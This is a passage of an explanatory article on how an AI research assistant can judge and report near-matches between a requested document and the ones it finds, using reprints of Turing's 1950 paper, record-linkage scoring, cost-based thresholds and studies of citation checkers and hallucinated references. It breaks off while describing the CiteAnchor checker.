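# How an AI research assistant should report uncertain or partial document matches

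## The task, and how a found document can differ from the one requested

An AI research assistant is a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text) with search tools. People use one to find papers, check references and summarise what others have written. Often a person wants a particular document and the search returns a near-match, which is a closely related document such as a reprint, an early draft, a translation, or a lecture by the same author with nearly the same title. The assistant has to work out how the near-match relates to the requested document and describe that relation without claiming more or less than the evidence supports.

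Alan Turing's best-known paper is a good test case because many editors have reprinted it. Suppose someone asks for "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", in which Turing proposed what people now call the Turing test. It appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950, volume 59, pages 433 to 460. The search finds one promising item, an essay by Turing called "Can a Machine Think?" in the fourth volume of *The World of Mathematics*, an anthology that James R. Newman published in 1956. The author is the same, but the title, date, place of publication and page numbers are all different.

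It is the same paper, but showing that takes a few steps. The Mathematical Association of America's listing, *The World of Mathematics, Vol. IV* (2009), gives Turing's name and the new title but nothing that connects them to *Mind*. The bookseller eCampus dates the anthology to 1956, with a Dover reprint in 2000, and the order of the contents suggests that the essay starts on page 2099 and runs for 25 pages. A review of the anthology in Ponticulus' *Megcsapottak rovat* describes the essay as Turing's test for machine thought by comparative questioning, which is suggestive, though Turing discussed the test more than once. Jack Copeland, introducing his 2004 reprint of Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), finds an early form of the test in a 1948 report and more discussion in broadcasts of 1951 and 1952. But the broadcasts weren't published until 1999, and the report until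 1969, according to the bibliography in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, so in 1956 Newman had only the *Mind* paper to reprint. Anyone with the book could check faster by seeing whether the essay begins "I propose to consider the question, 'Can machines think?'"

### From request to report

The person describes the document, usually from memory and often with a detail wrong. The assistant turns the description into queries for a web search engine or a bibliographic index, a database that holds records about publications (author, title, journal, date) but seldom the publications themselves. The search returns candidates, which are documents or records that might match the request. The assistant reads anything from the full text of a candidate to the few lines a search engine displays, then reports what it found. Because the person sees only the report, an error at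 any step looks much the same to them.

Many index records rely on a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that a publisher or archive registers for a document so that links survive a change of web address. Crossref registers DOIs mainly for scholarly publishers, DataCite mainly for data archives and repositories, and both store the descriptive record that comes with the registration. A DOI identifies a particular publication of a text, so the same essay can have more than one. Turing's article in *Mind* has one DOI, and the chapter of Copeland's book that reprints it has another.

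Most assistants answer by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search adds passages to the model's input and the model writes its answer from them. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tools across the whole research process, lists RAG as one of five families of method. It finds that the tools work best on structured tasks where retrieved sources ground the answer and someone can check it externally. Finding a known paper should be such a task.

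Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with web search the title and lead author of 931 papers and asked for a reference entry for each. The models got 83.6 percent of individual fields right (author, year, journal, DOI and so on), but only 50.9 percent of entries had every field right. They were most accurate on author names, at 91.1 percent, and less accurate on page numbers (77.5 percent) and DOIs (75.5 percent), which readers need to find the exact document. For papers from 2025 and 2026, they got only 65 percent of fields right, compared with 92.7 percent for famous older papers, even though they ran a search for nearly all of the recent ones. The three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) now have successors, so the study is a better guide to where errors occur than to how many a current assistant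 would make.

An identification is a claim that a candidate is the requested document. An assistant is overclaiming if it has seen only the anthology's contents list but says it has found Turing's 1950 paper, even though the claim happens to be true. It is also overclaiming if its search fails and it reports that "no such paper exists". It is underclaiming if it has compared the two texts and found them the same, but still writes that the essay "may be related" to the request, which leaves the person to repeat the comparison.

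Sometimes the evidence neither establishes a source nor rules one out. The request is then unresolved, and the assistant should abstain from naming any source as the answer, though it can still show what it found. Calibration is a property of many answers together. If an assistant attaches 80 percent confidence to each of a hundred identifications, about eighty should be right.

### Work, expression, manifestation, item

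Cataloguers faced this problem long before language models existed, and they have a good vocabulary for it. The Library Reference Model, which the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) issued in 2017, distinguishes four things that people ordinarily all call "the paper".

The work is the intellectual creation, in this case Turing's argument, regardless of wording or language. An expression is the work realised in particular words or other signs. The English text in *Mind* is one expression, and a German translation is another. A manifestation is a publication, meaning all the copies that share the same content and physical form. The October 1950 issue of *Mind*, Newman's volume and Copeland's volume are three different manifestations. An item is a single copy. The scan of Turing's article with a University of Virginia download stamp dated April 11, 2013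 is about as close to an item as a digital file can be.

A document can match a request at one of these levels but not at the next. Someone who wants to follow Turing's argument needs the work, so the anthology is enough. Someone who wants to quote him needs the English expression, and the anthology will probably do once the assistant has checked that Newman did not cut or alter the text. But someone correcting the footnote "*Mind*, p. 442" needs one specific manifestation, and the anthology is no use. A historian who wants to see what a particular reader wrote in the margin needs an item.

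In an anthology such as Newman's, a single manifestation holds many expressions by many authors, so the date, publisher and ISBN belong to the volume rather than to Turing's essay. The new title is also ambiguous, because MAA lists "Can a Machine Think?" both as the name of Turing's essay and as part of the heading for a group of essays that also includes work by John von Neumann and Claude Shannon.

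The line between expressions is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Copeland renumbered the footnotes and replaced *Mind*'s internal page references with his own, partly because some of the numbers in *Mind* seemed to refer to pages of Turing's typescript, which is lost. On a strict reading, any such change makes a new expression. Few cataloguers would treat it as one, and for most requests they are right, but the difference would matter to someone quoting one of those cross-references.

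### What each kind of candidate permits

The facts an assistant can carry over from the document it found to the one the person asked for depend on how the two documents are related.

| Relation of the candidate to the request | Safe to carry over | Not safe to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | Wording, page numbers, date, claims of priority | Headings and catalogue details that the host added; the absence of later corrections |
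| Reprint | Authorship and argument; wording, after a comparison with the original | Page numbers, title, date, completeness |
| Preprint, when the person wants the published version | The preprint's own wording and date, with the label "preprint" | Published wording, page numbers, final figures |
| Published version, when the person wants the preprint | The published wording and page numbers | What the authors wrote first, and when |
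| Revised edition | Its own wording and corrections, under its own date | The earlier edition's wording; the earlier date for new material |
| Translation | The argument, in paraphrase | Exact wording, page numbers, points that turn on word choice |
| Excerpt | The words it contains | Any claim about what the rest contains or leaves out |
| Review or citing page | Evidence that the document exists; leads to its date and place of publication | The document's wording, beyond direct quotations; the reviewer's reading as the author's own |
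| Different work with a similar title | Nothing, except as a lead | Everything |
| No real work fits the request | Which details belong to which real works | Any citation in the form requested |

Even the first row needs care, because a correct copy can have incorrect citation details. The University of Miami's web copy of Turing's paper gives the volume as 49 instead of 59, and the bibliography of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as 50. A copy at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County has the right volume but gives the last page as 560 instead of 460. All three lead to the right paper. An assistant that rejected every candidate with a mismatched number would discard them, and one that copied the heading into a citation would repeat the error. The two university copies also share a typing error in the first paragraph, a comma before a capital letter where Copeland's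 text has a full stop. They very likely come from the same transcription, so their agreement about the wording counts as evidence from only one source.

Page numbers cause the most serious errors with reprints. Copeland's chapter happens to start on page 433, as the *Mind* article does, but pages 433 to 440 contain his own introduction, and Turing's text starts on page 441. Anyone who mistakes p. 436 of Copeland's book for p. 436 of *Mind* will attribute Copeland's words to Turing. Subtracting a fixed number of pages doesn't correct the numbering, because Copeland's is eight pages ahead of *Mind*'s at the start of Turing's text and only three ahead by the closing passage.

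Dates matter most when someone wants to know who came first. Turing died in June 1954, so an assistant that dates the test from Newman's anthology places his proposal two years after his death. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy published a well-known objection to the test in 1956, arguing that a machine could in principle pass by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The anthology's date would put Turing's proposal in the same year as this objection. News stories raise the same problem on a shorter timescale, since chatbots often cite a syndicated copy instead of the original.

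A reprint can be the right text and still be incomplete. According to the review in Ponticulus, the anthology has long excerpts, including nearly a third of Hermann Weyl's book on symmetry, so Newman was evidently willing to cut. Turing's essay fills 28 pages in *Mind* and 25 in the anthology, but the pages may hold different numbers of words, so the page counts don't show whether anything was cut. The assistant would have to check that the anthology has all seven sections and the same ending. Until then, it can fairly call the text "a reprint of the paper" but not "the complete paper".

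Readers can mistake a preprint's date for the publication date, and the text may have changed since it was posted. Bernardo Gonçalves posted *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* as a preprint in January 2024. The journal version is on pages 36 to 49 of an issue of *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing*, and readers cannot work out those page numbers from the preprint. The online draft of a book review, *The Legacy of Alan Turing, Volumes 1 and 2*, opens with a notice that it differs from the published version and that readers should not quote it. Authors can also revise a preprint. The survey by Kong and colleagues is marked as the version of July 20, 2026, and a person who remembers a sentence from an earlier version may not find it there.

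Corrections are often published as separate documents. Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which introduced the universal Turing machine, is on pages 230 to 265 of volume 42 of the *Proceedings of the London Mathematical Society*. His correction is on pages 544 to 546 of volume 43, and the Turing bibliography at Netlib, an online archive for mathematical computing, lists it separately under almost the same title. A perfect copy of the 1936 paper therefore contains the errors that Turing later fixed. This is fine for someone who only wants to know what he wrote in 1936, but someone who wants to build on the proof needs both documents, and the assistant should mention the correction even though nobody asked for it.

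A puzzling title may come from a translation. The German publisher Reclam sells a bilingual edition of Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* under the title "Können Maschinen denken?" ("Can machines think?"). A German reader who asks in English for Turing's "Can Machines Think?" may well mean the 1950 paper. If the reader also supplies a quotation, it could have been translated back into English from the German, and an exact-phrase search could then fail even though the document exists.

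A review can be mistaken for the work it reviews when the two share a title. The draft mentioned above has the same title as the two volumes it reviews, *The Legacy of Alan Turing, Volumes 1 and 2*. It lists their editors, publisher, year and price, which is excellent evidence that they exist. It also cites Turing's 1950 paper correctly, but it doesn't contain the text of the volumes or the paper. An assistant that reads the review and reports on "the book" is reporting one reviewer's opinion, including the opinion that the contributions are of very uneven quality.

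A mismatch is harder to catch when the same author has works with similar titles. Turing gave a BBC talk called "Can digital computers think?" on May 15, 1951, which *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) lists separately from the 1950 paper. In January 1952 he took part in a broadcast discussion, "Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?" A catalogue record from the library network NOBLE has both in the same contents list as the paper. On titles alone, "Can digital computers think?" is a far closer match to "Can a Machine Think?" than "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which shares no words with it. Yet the talk's content is different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing was less certain there about the argument from Gödel's theorem than he had been in 1950, and he brought in quantum mechanics, so an assistant that presented the talk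 as the paper would date his uncertainty a year too early.

Conversely, one document can go by two names. A typescript by Turing on the Enigma cipher machine, which the US National Security Agency released in 1996, circulated as "Turing's Treatise on Enigma". British sources later showed that the correct title was "Mathematical Theory of ENIGMA Machine". A different title would be a poor reason to tell someone that the document they requested is missing.

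Finally, a request may match no document. Suppose the person asks for "Turing's 1956 article in *Mind*". No such article exists, although Turing and *Mind* are real and 1956 is the date of a real reprint. Librarians now get requests like this for works that chatbots have invented. Here a muddled memory is at least as likely an explanation, and the individual details still lead to the 1950 paper.

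### Citations that mix versions

The assistant can also introduce this mistake itself. For example, it might open the anthology's record, Copeland's reprint and a bibliography, then cite Turing, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", *Mind*, 1956, page 442, for the remark that the odds in the game may be "weighted too heavily against the machine". The title and journal come from the original, the date from Newman's anthology, and the page number from Copeland's reprint. The result is a chimeric reference, in which every detail has a real source but no publication matches the whole. A reader who opens *Mind* at page 442 finds a different passage, the prediction that by the end of the century people will speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

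The assistant should cite one published version at a time, taking the title, date, page numbers and quotation from the one it read. If the original date matters, the assistant should add it separately, as in "Turing's paper of 1950, in Copeland's edition of 2004, page 442." This is longer and a little awkward, but a reader can use it to find the right sentence. The assistant can safely substitute the more respectable-looking details from *Mind* only after someone has found the sentence there.

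The chance of mixing versions varies by field. In Rao and Callison-Burch's initial sample of 997 papers, 13.4 percent had both a published version and a preprint on arXiv. The share was 44.8 percent in quantum computing and 0.4 percent in medicine. It was only 2 percent in artificial intelligence, which looks much too low because authors in that field routinely post preprints. The method could find only versions that the OpenAlex index had linked to each paper, so it probably missed many.

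That matters for their results. They reasonably hold that citing the preprint of a conference paper is not a hallucination, since the preprint is a different version of the same paper. But among the 94 journal or conference names they judged plainly wrong, one common pattern was "arXiv preprint" for a paper that had appeared at a conference. If OpenAlex had not linked the preprint, an accurate reference to it would count as an error.

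The scoring can also err in the model's favour. It checks each field separately and accepts a value that matches any known version, so an entry with the preprint's year and the journal's volume number can score full marks even though it matches no published version. The study is still the most careful attempt here to account for different versions of a document. It found that when a model got the entry type, author or year wrong, it also got the journal and DOI wrong in roughly three quarters to nine tenths of cases. A cluster of wrong details suggests that the model has described a different document, while one wrong page number in an otherwise good entry is more likely a slip.

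### The relation labels that indexes already hold

An assistant can sometimes look these relations up instead of inferring them, because the DOI registration agencies have fields for them. Crossref lets a publisher declare that one DOI "isPreprintOf", "isTranslationOf", "isReviewOf" or "isVersionOf" another, as well as "isExpressionOf" and "isManifestationOf", which use librarians' terms. It handles corrections and retractions through separate update notices that link to the original article. DataCite's list overlaps with Crossref's and includes "IsIdenticalTo", "IsNewVersionOf", "IsVariantFormOf", "IsPartOf" and "Obsoletes".

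A label is better evidence than similar titles, because someone responsible for the document put it there. A missing label means very little, because publishers and archives fill in these fields unevenly and a label can only link two documents if both have records. Neither list has a term for a reprint under a new title; "isVariantFormOf" and "isManifestationOf" come closest. An anthology essay from 1956 is unlikely to have a DOI, so for Newman's "Can a Machine Think?" the assistant must compare the texts.

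## Scoring how well a candidate fits the request

A request and a candidate usually agree in some details and differ in others, and some details are stronger evidence of a match than others. Unrelated papers often share a year, but if the request and the candidate have the same long, unusual title, they probably refer to the same paper. Statisticians have a method for adding up this kind of evidence, developed for record linkage, the task of deciding whether two records, such as a birth certificate and a marriage certificate, concern the same person. An assistant can treat the person's request as one record and the candidate's catalogue entry as the other.

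The crudest method counts the fields on which two records agree. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) describes a rule that accepts two records as a match if they agree on every shared field, and a looser one that allows a fixed number of disagreements. Both rules give a shared year the same weight as a shared title. Howard Newcombe and colleagues avoided this in 1959, when they used a computer to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. They calculated how much more likely each pattern of agreement was for a true match than for a false one. Their method found about 98.3 percent of the true matches, and about 0.7 percent of its links were wrong. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) gave the approach the mathematical form that linkage software still uses.

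### Weights for agreement and disagreement

Each field needs two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same thing, and the second, u, is the chance that it agrees when they describe different things. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the free linkage program Splink, explains m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. For example, u is fairly high for publication year, because thousands of unrelated papers come out every year, and tiny for a full title.

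From m and u come two weights for each field, as *Privacy preserving linkage using multiple match-keys* sets out:

- if the field agrees, log₂(m / u)
- if the field disagrees, log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))

Any base of logarithm works. With base 2, each extra point doubles the odds that the records match.

A field can be strong evidence in one direction and weak in the other. *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*, a study of English hospital records, put m at 0.68 and u at 0.00001 for a patient's postcode. Agreement on postcode adds about 16 points because strangers almost never share one, while disagreement subtracts only 1.6 because people move house. For sex, the study put m at 0.9 and u at 0.5, so agreement adds less than one point and disagreement subtracts 2.3.

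Fellegi and Sunter's method also gives agreement on a rare value more weight than agreement on a common one, so a match on "Turing" counts for more than a match on "Smith". It gives a weight of zero to any field missing from either record. This suits requests made from memory, because a person who leaves out the journal has given no evidence against any journal.

The assistant adds up the weights and compares the total with two thresholds. A total above the upper threshold makes the pair a match, and one below the lower threshold makes it a non-match. Fellegi and Sunter call anything in between a possible link, which they expected someone to settle by hand. They proved that, for chosen acceptable rates of false links and missed links, no other rule leaves fewer possible links.

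### A candidate worked through

The previous section mentioned a request for "Turing's 1956 article in *Mind*". The best candidate is his 1950 article. The probabilities below are illustrative, as is the index of a million records. We assume that exactly one record is the document the person wants.

| Field | Request | Candidate | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Turing | Turing | 0.95 | 0.00005 | +14.2 |
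| Journal | *Mind* | *Mind* | 0.80 | 0.001 | +9.6 |
| Year | 1956 | 1950 | 0.80 | 0.02 | −2.3 |
| Title | not given | "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" | – | – | 0 |
| Prior odds | – | – | – | – | −19.9 |
| Total | | | | | +1.6 |

The three fields add up to 21.5 points, so the evidence is about three million times more likely if this is the right article than if it isn't. But there are a million records in which a coincidence could occur. Before we compare any fields, the odds that a given record is the right one are 1 to 999,999, or −19.9 as a base-2 logarithm. Adding this to 21.5 leaves 1.6 points, or odds of about 3 to 1, which is a probability of 76 percent.

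Fellegi and Sunter's theorem doesn't use prior odds, because they set limits on two separate error rates, one among true matches and one among non-matches. A designer can use those rates to predict how often a system will fail. But a person with one request wants to know whether this candidate is the right one. That depends on how many wrong records could have matched by accident, and on whether the index contains the right record at all. If only half of such requests refer to anything in the index, the prior odds halve and the probability that the candidate is right falls to 61 percent.

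Small changes to the request have large effects. If the person had given the correct year, it would have added 5.3 points instead of subtracting 2.3, and the probability would have been 99.8 percent. A correct title would be enough to identify the paper even with the wrong year.

The assistant can count agreement on author and journal in the prior odds or in the weights, but counting it in both makes the sum wrong. An assistant seldom compares a request with every record in an index. It usually searches for something like "Turing Mind" and looks at the first ten results. The prior odds for each of those ten are much better than one in a million, but nearly all of them agree on author and journal because the search selected them for it. Among these results, u for those two fields is close to 1, so agreement on them is almost no evidence of a match.

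The sum also assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently once we know whether the records match. Reprints break this assumption. Suppose the person had asked for Turing's "Can a Machine Think?", *Mind*, 1956, taking the title and the year from Newman's anthology. With an illustrative m of 0.6 for the title, the disagreement subtracts another 1.3 points and the probability drops to 55 percent. But the person made both mistakes because they know the paper from the reprint. If 70 percent of people who give the wrong year also give the wrong title, the second mistake should subtract only half a point, and the probability is 68 percent. Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage withstands such departures well when the files hold enough identifying information, but a request with three details often doesn't hold enough.

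Even a high match probability applies to only one pair of records. Tepping (1968) pointed out in *A Model for Optimum Linkage of Records* that a model of this kind can link one record to several others. An assistant that names a source only when one candidate remains therefore still has to score the other candidates.

### A formula with fixed weights

Tools that check references often use something simpler. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four language models to write short academic paragraphs with references, without letting them search. They then checked all 17,443 references automatically. Their program looks up each reference's DOI in Crossref, if it has one, and searches for the title in Crossref and in Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. It scores each candidate with

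s = 0.60 t + 0.20 a + 0.15 y + 0.05 v

Here t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap in authors' surnames and v the similarity of the journal or conference names, each between 0 and 1. The year score y is 1 for the same year, 0.5 for a difference of one year and 0 otherwise. A reference gets the label Existing if it scores at least 0.85, Unresolved if it scores from 0.60 up to but not including 0.85, and Fabricated if it scores below 0.60 or has no candidate.

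The formula is easy to understand and quick to run, and its two cut-offs resemble Fellegi and Sunter's thresholds. But the authors chose the weights themselves and use the same ones for every reference. A matching title adds 0.60 whether it is "Introduction" or "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". A complete mismatch of authors never lowers the score by more than 0.20. These three cases show the consequences.

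| Reference and best candidate | t | a | y | v | s | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's "Can a Machine Think?" (1956), compared with the *Mind* article | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 | Fabricated |
| A book review, compared with another critic's review of the same book in the same journal and year | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | Unresolved |
| A real paper with three of its ten authors right and seven invented | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | Existing |

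In the first case, the candidate is the real essay that the reference describes. The titles share no whole words, so t comes only from shared letters, chiefly "machine" inside "machinery", and its exact value depends on the software. The reference would be classed as Fabricated unless t exceeded 0.62. Another author's paper called "Can a Machine Think?" would score 0.60 on its title alone and rank above Turing's article.

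The second case is plausible because reviewers often use the book's title as the title of the review. If the index lacks the requested review, the other review scores 0.80, or 0.75 if it appeared in an unrelated journal. That is far higher than the correct work scored in the first case. Under Fellegi and Sunter's method, a wrong author on a short, single-authored piece would rightly count heavily against the candidate.

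In the third case the label is correct because the paper exists, but anyone who takes Existing to mean that the reference is correct will credit the paper to seven people who didn't write it. The result also depends on how the program measures overlap, which Zhao and colleagues do not define further. Dividing the three correct names by the ten listed gives 0.3. If the program instead divides by all seventeen distinct names in the two lists, the overlap is 0.18 and the score falls to 0.84, just inside the Unresolved range.

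The program can also accept a correction in place of the original paper. Zhao and colleagues compare titles with a "token-set ratio", which in common software gives a full score when one title contains every word of the other. Turing's correction to his 1936 paper has the paper's title with a couple of words added. If a search for the paper returned only the correction, the title, author and journal would bring its score to 0.85 even with no credit for the year, and the program would accept it.

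*sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a checking tool that multiplies its scores for title, authors, year and venue instead of adding them. A very low score on one field can rule out a candidate, so a good title cannot make up for entirely wrong authors. This is closer to Fellegi and Sunter's method, which adds logarithms and so amounts to multiplying. The disadvantage is that the year score falls steeply once the gap exceeds a year, so the tool would almost certainly reject the 1950 article for the person who wrote 1956. The tool also has only one cut-off, at 0.70, and treats everything below it as not found.

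Samsonau's search is less strict than his scoring. It looks for the first author's surname and the title as loose text and retrieves up to ten candidates. It does not filter by year, because if the request had the wrong year, a filter would remove the right paper before the tool could score it. Fellegi and Sunter likewise pointed out that when a program divides files into blocks to save time, any pair it never compares becomes a non-match by default.

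### What a middle score means

To test whether Unresolved means "probably real, with a mistake in it", Zhao and colleagues checked 100 references by hand, using Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer science bibliography. The program had labelled 35 of them Unresolved. Only 4 of those were real, 16 were fabricated, and the checkers could not settle the other 15 either.

The outer labels were more accurate. Of 32 references labelled Existing, 31 existed. Of 33 labelled Fabricated, 29 were fabricated, 2 were real and 2 remained unsettled. The program agreed with the human checkers on 75 of the 100 references. Most of its mistakes were fabricated references that it had placed in the middle category, usually because they overlapped with an unrelated real paper.

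Thirty-five references is a small sample, and the true share of fabrications among such cases could be from about 30 to 62 percent. The references also came from models writing without a search tool, which often invent references. Even with the best combination of model and instructions, the program could confirm only 47.5 percent of them. The prior odds matter here, as they did in the Turing example. An article that a person remembers reading is much more likely to exist, so a middle score on their request is more likely to mean a real document with a detail wrong.

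A middle score therefore justifies checking further and showing the candidate to the person as a lead, with the matching and conflicting details. It doesn't justify naming the candidate as the requested document, because at most 19 of the 35 references (54 percent) were real, counting all 15 unsettled ones. It also doesn't justify saying that the document doesn't exist, since at least 4 of the 35 were real.

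Searching another index for the same title helps if the first index has gaps, but it can't help with a retitled reprint. To identify a reprint like that, the assistant has to check something the formula leaves out, such as the opening sentence or a note saying where the text first appeared.

### Who wrote the request

Fellegi and Sunter allowed weights from one pair of files to be reused on another only if the process that produced the records had stayed the same. Requests to an assistant come from at least two processes, since some people type what they remember and others paste in a reference that a chatbot wrote. These requests contain different mistakes, so m, the probability that a field agrees when the candidate is the right document, differs between them for nearly every field.

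The clearest evidence on chatbots' mistakes comes from Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4 percent had a title that matched no paper in four indexes. Another 30.9 percent gave the title of a real paper and an identifier that led to it. Of these, 97.1 percent had the right journal and 95.8 percent had the right year, but only 51.7 percent had the right author list. When the list was wrong, the models had typically given the correct first author and invented the rest.

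Those figures are too high for the journal and the year because they cover only references whose identifier worked. Another 2,948 responses gave a real title but no working identifier, and of these, 67.7 percent had the right journal and 65.0 percent had the right year. Combining the two groups gives a better estimate of m for a reference to a real paper: about 0.89 for the journal, 0.87 for the year and 0.72 for having at least one identifier that leads to the right place. A wrong identifier can lead to an unrelated paper. One model gave the exact title of a study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper, so an assistant that followed the number and ignored the title would fetch the wrong paper.

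How much a wrong author list should count against a candidate can depend on which chatbot produced the reference. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced real papers with working identifiers about equally often, in 77.6 and 76.6 percent of responses. But Opus got the authors right in 78.7 percent of those references, and Sonnet in only 28.7 percent. If the chance of an unrelated paper having the same full author list is negligible, a wrong list subtracts about 2.2 points for a reference from Opus but only half a point for one from Sonnet, because Sonnet often gets co-authors wrong even when the paper is real.

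The pattern changes again when models can search the web. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three such models and found that the first author's surname was right in 90.7 percent of entries and the full set of surnames in 79.6 percent. Of the 310 entries with the right first surname but not the right full set, a third only left out co-authors, 27 percent differed only in how they wrote the names, and about 23 percent listed substantially different people. A scorer should therefore check whether each name in the request appears in the candidate's record. This catches invented names but accepts shortened lists, which would be penalised if the lists had to be identical.

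Rao and Callison-Burch count a missing field as an error, which makes some fields look less reliable than they are. Issue numbers were right in 72.0 percent of entries, the lowest of any field, but in 24.9 percent the model had left the number out. When a model did give an issue number, it was right about 96 percent of the time. The same adjustment raises the figure for DOIs to about 90 percent. Since a missing field has a weight of zero in Fellegi and Sunter's method, m should be based on the higher figures. At 90 percent, a DOI that leads to the wrong paper subtracts about 3.3 points, much less than a matching title can add.

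Accuracy drops much more for recent papers in some citation fields than in others. It fell from 93.2 to 41.4 percent for page numbers and from 90.0 to 52.2 percent for DOIs, but only to 79.8 percent for first authors. A wrong page number in a chatbot's reference to a recent paper is therefore very weak evidence that the assistant has found the wrong paper.

These errors also tend to occur together. If wrong years and wrong DOIs were unrelated, about 3 percent of entries would have both, but about 11 percent do. A scorer that adds a full penalty for each therefore often penalizes one mistake twice. Still, most flawed references from these models point to the right paper. Of the 1,372 entries with any error, 895 had only one or two, and just 14 had three or more fields taken from a different source.

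Someone recalling an article may give an approximate year or paraphrase the title, but they are unlikely to make up seven co-authors. If a person types in several names from memory and none appears on the candidate, that is strong evidence against it. The same mismatch in a pasted reference is much weaker evidence. An assistant that can't tell whether the details were recalled or pasted should score the candidate using the weights for each case, and treat it as unsettled if the answers differ.

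### Setting the thresholds by cost

Tepping, who worked at the US Bureau of the Census, derived thresholds from the cost of each mistake. His example was a magazine publisher matching new orders to its list of subscribers. The publisher's staff estimated that linking an order to the wrong subscriber cost $6.01 and that missing a true match cost $2.59. They also estimated the costs of intermediate actions, such as provisionally treating the order as a match while someone investigated.

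Tepping could then work out which action had the lowest expected cost for any probability of a match. Above 92 percent, the publisher should link the records outright. Between 64 and 92 percent, it should provisionally treat them as a match and investigate, and between 19 and 64 percent, it should provisionally treat them as different and investigate. Below 19 percent, it should treat them as different. Doing nothing until more information arrived was never the cheapest choice. Without the intermediate actions, the publisher would have had a single cut-off at 70 percent.

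The same reasoning works for an assistant that can name the candidate as the requested document, present it as a possibility, or leave it out. Let p be the probability that the candidate is right, F the loss from naming the wrong document, N the loss from leaving out the right one, and c the loss from presenting a possibility, which is mainly the time the person spends checking it. Naming the candidate has a lower expected loss than presenting it as a possibility when p is above 1 − c/F. Leaving it out has a lower expected loss than presenting it when p is below c/N.

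Suppose checking a candidate takes the person 5 minutes, missing the document means 20 more minutes of searching, and a false identification takes 100 minutes to sort out later. The thresholds are then 95 and 25 percent, so the Turing candidate, at 76 percent, is a possibility. Someone who only wants something to read on the train might lose 10 minutes to a wrong identification. That lowers the upper threshold to 50 percent, so the assistant can simply name the article. An editor about to print a correction might lose 500 minutes to a mistake, which raises the upper threshold to 99 percent.

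The scores of Zhao and colleagues can't go straight into this calculation, because a score of 0.86 doesn't mean an 86 percent chance of being right. Their audit gives a rough conversion for references written by models without search. About 97 percent of those labelled Existing were real, compared with between 11 and 54 percent of those labelled Unresolved and between 6 and 12 percent of those labelled Fabricated. With the first set of values, the assistant would leave out every candidate in the Fabricated group. But a historian looking for a forgotten essay might consider missing it as bad as losing 100 minutes or more. That lowers the bottom threshold to 5 percent or less, so even candidates for references labelled Fabricated are worth five minutes of checking.

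## Deciding whether the evidence points to one source

A match score measures how well a request fits a candidate, but it combines two questions that an assistant should answer separately: whether any detail in the request is wrong, and whether the request still identifies one real work. The answer to one doesn't settle the other, as four requests for something by Turing show.

| | Fits one work | Fits more than one |
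|---|---|---|
| Every detail is right | "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", *Mind*, 1950 | His BBC broadcast about whether machines can think (there were at least two, in 1951 and 1952) |
| A detail is wrong | "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", *Mind*, 1956 | His 1953 BBC broadcast about whether machines can think |

Both requests in the bottom row have the wrong year. The assistant can still name the *Mind* article and point out the mistake, but it can't tell which broadcast the person means. The request in the top right contains no mistake, but the assistant can't tell which source it refers to either.

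*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that relies on a single score. It retrieves the best candidate for a citation, and a language model rates how well the two agree from 0 to 10. The checker labels the citation exact at 7.25 or more, a minor hallucination (a real paper with wrong details) from 1.25 up to 7.25, and a major hallucination (no such paper) below 1.25. The labels were right for 88.9 percent of 792 test citations, but a language model had created the faulty citations by altering or rewriting real references. The checker also keeps only one candidate, so it can't detect when another would fit equally well.

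Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, object that a single score hides which details don't match. Their checker compares each field separately and labels doubtful cases, such as an author's nickname, Potential. Comparing fields separately shows the user what is wrong with a reference, but the checker gives the same label, Hallucinated, to a real paper cited with the wrong authors and a paper that never existed.

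Conferences haven't agreed on a definition of hallucination, and it is disputed whether a real work cited inaccurately should count as one. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, compared a range of citation checkers and found that which one performed best depended on whether such citations were counted. A checker that reports the error and the source separately is useful under any of the definitions.

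### How CiteAnchor reaches a decision

In *CITEANCHOR*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) built a program that looks for records of a cited work, checks the reference against them field by field, and then decides whether the evidence identifies one source.

A language model first extracts the title, authors, identifier, venue and year from the reference. Simple cues then suggest the type of source, such as an ISBN for a book or a volume number for a paper. The program follows any DOI, arXiv number or web address in the reference and queries indexes such as Crossref and OpenAlex. It searches Google Scholar and Google only if these produce no plausible candidate, so 87 percent of 3,356 test citations needed no paid search. If a wrong detail seems to be blocking the search, the program drops it and tries again, perhaps with the title alone.

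Next, the program marks each field as a match, a conflict or missing. Missing covers both an absent detail and a comparison too close to call. For titles it calculates two figures:

- overlap = shared words ÷ words in the longer title
- containment = shared words ÷ words in the shorter title

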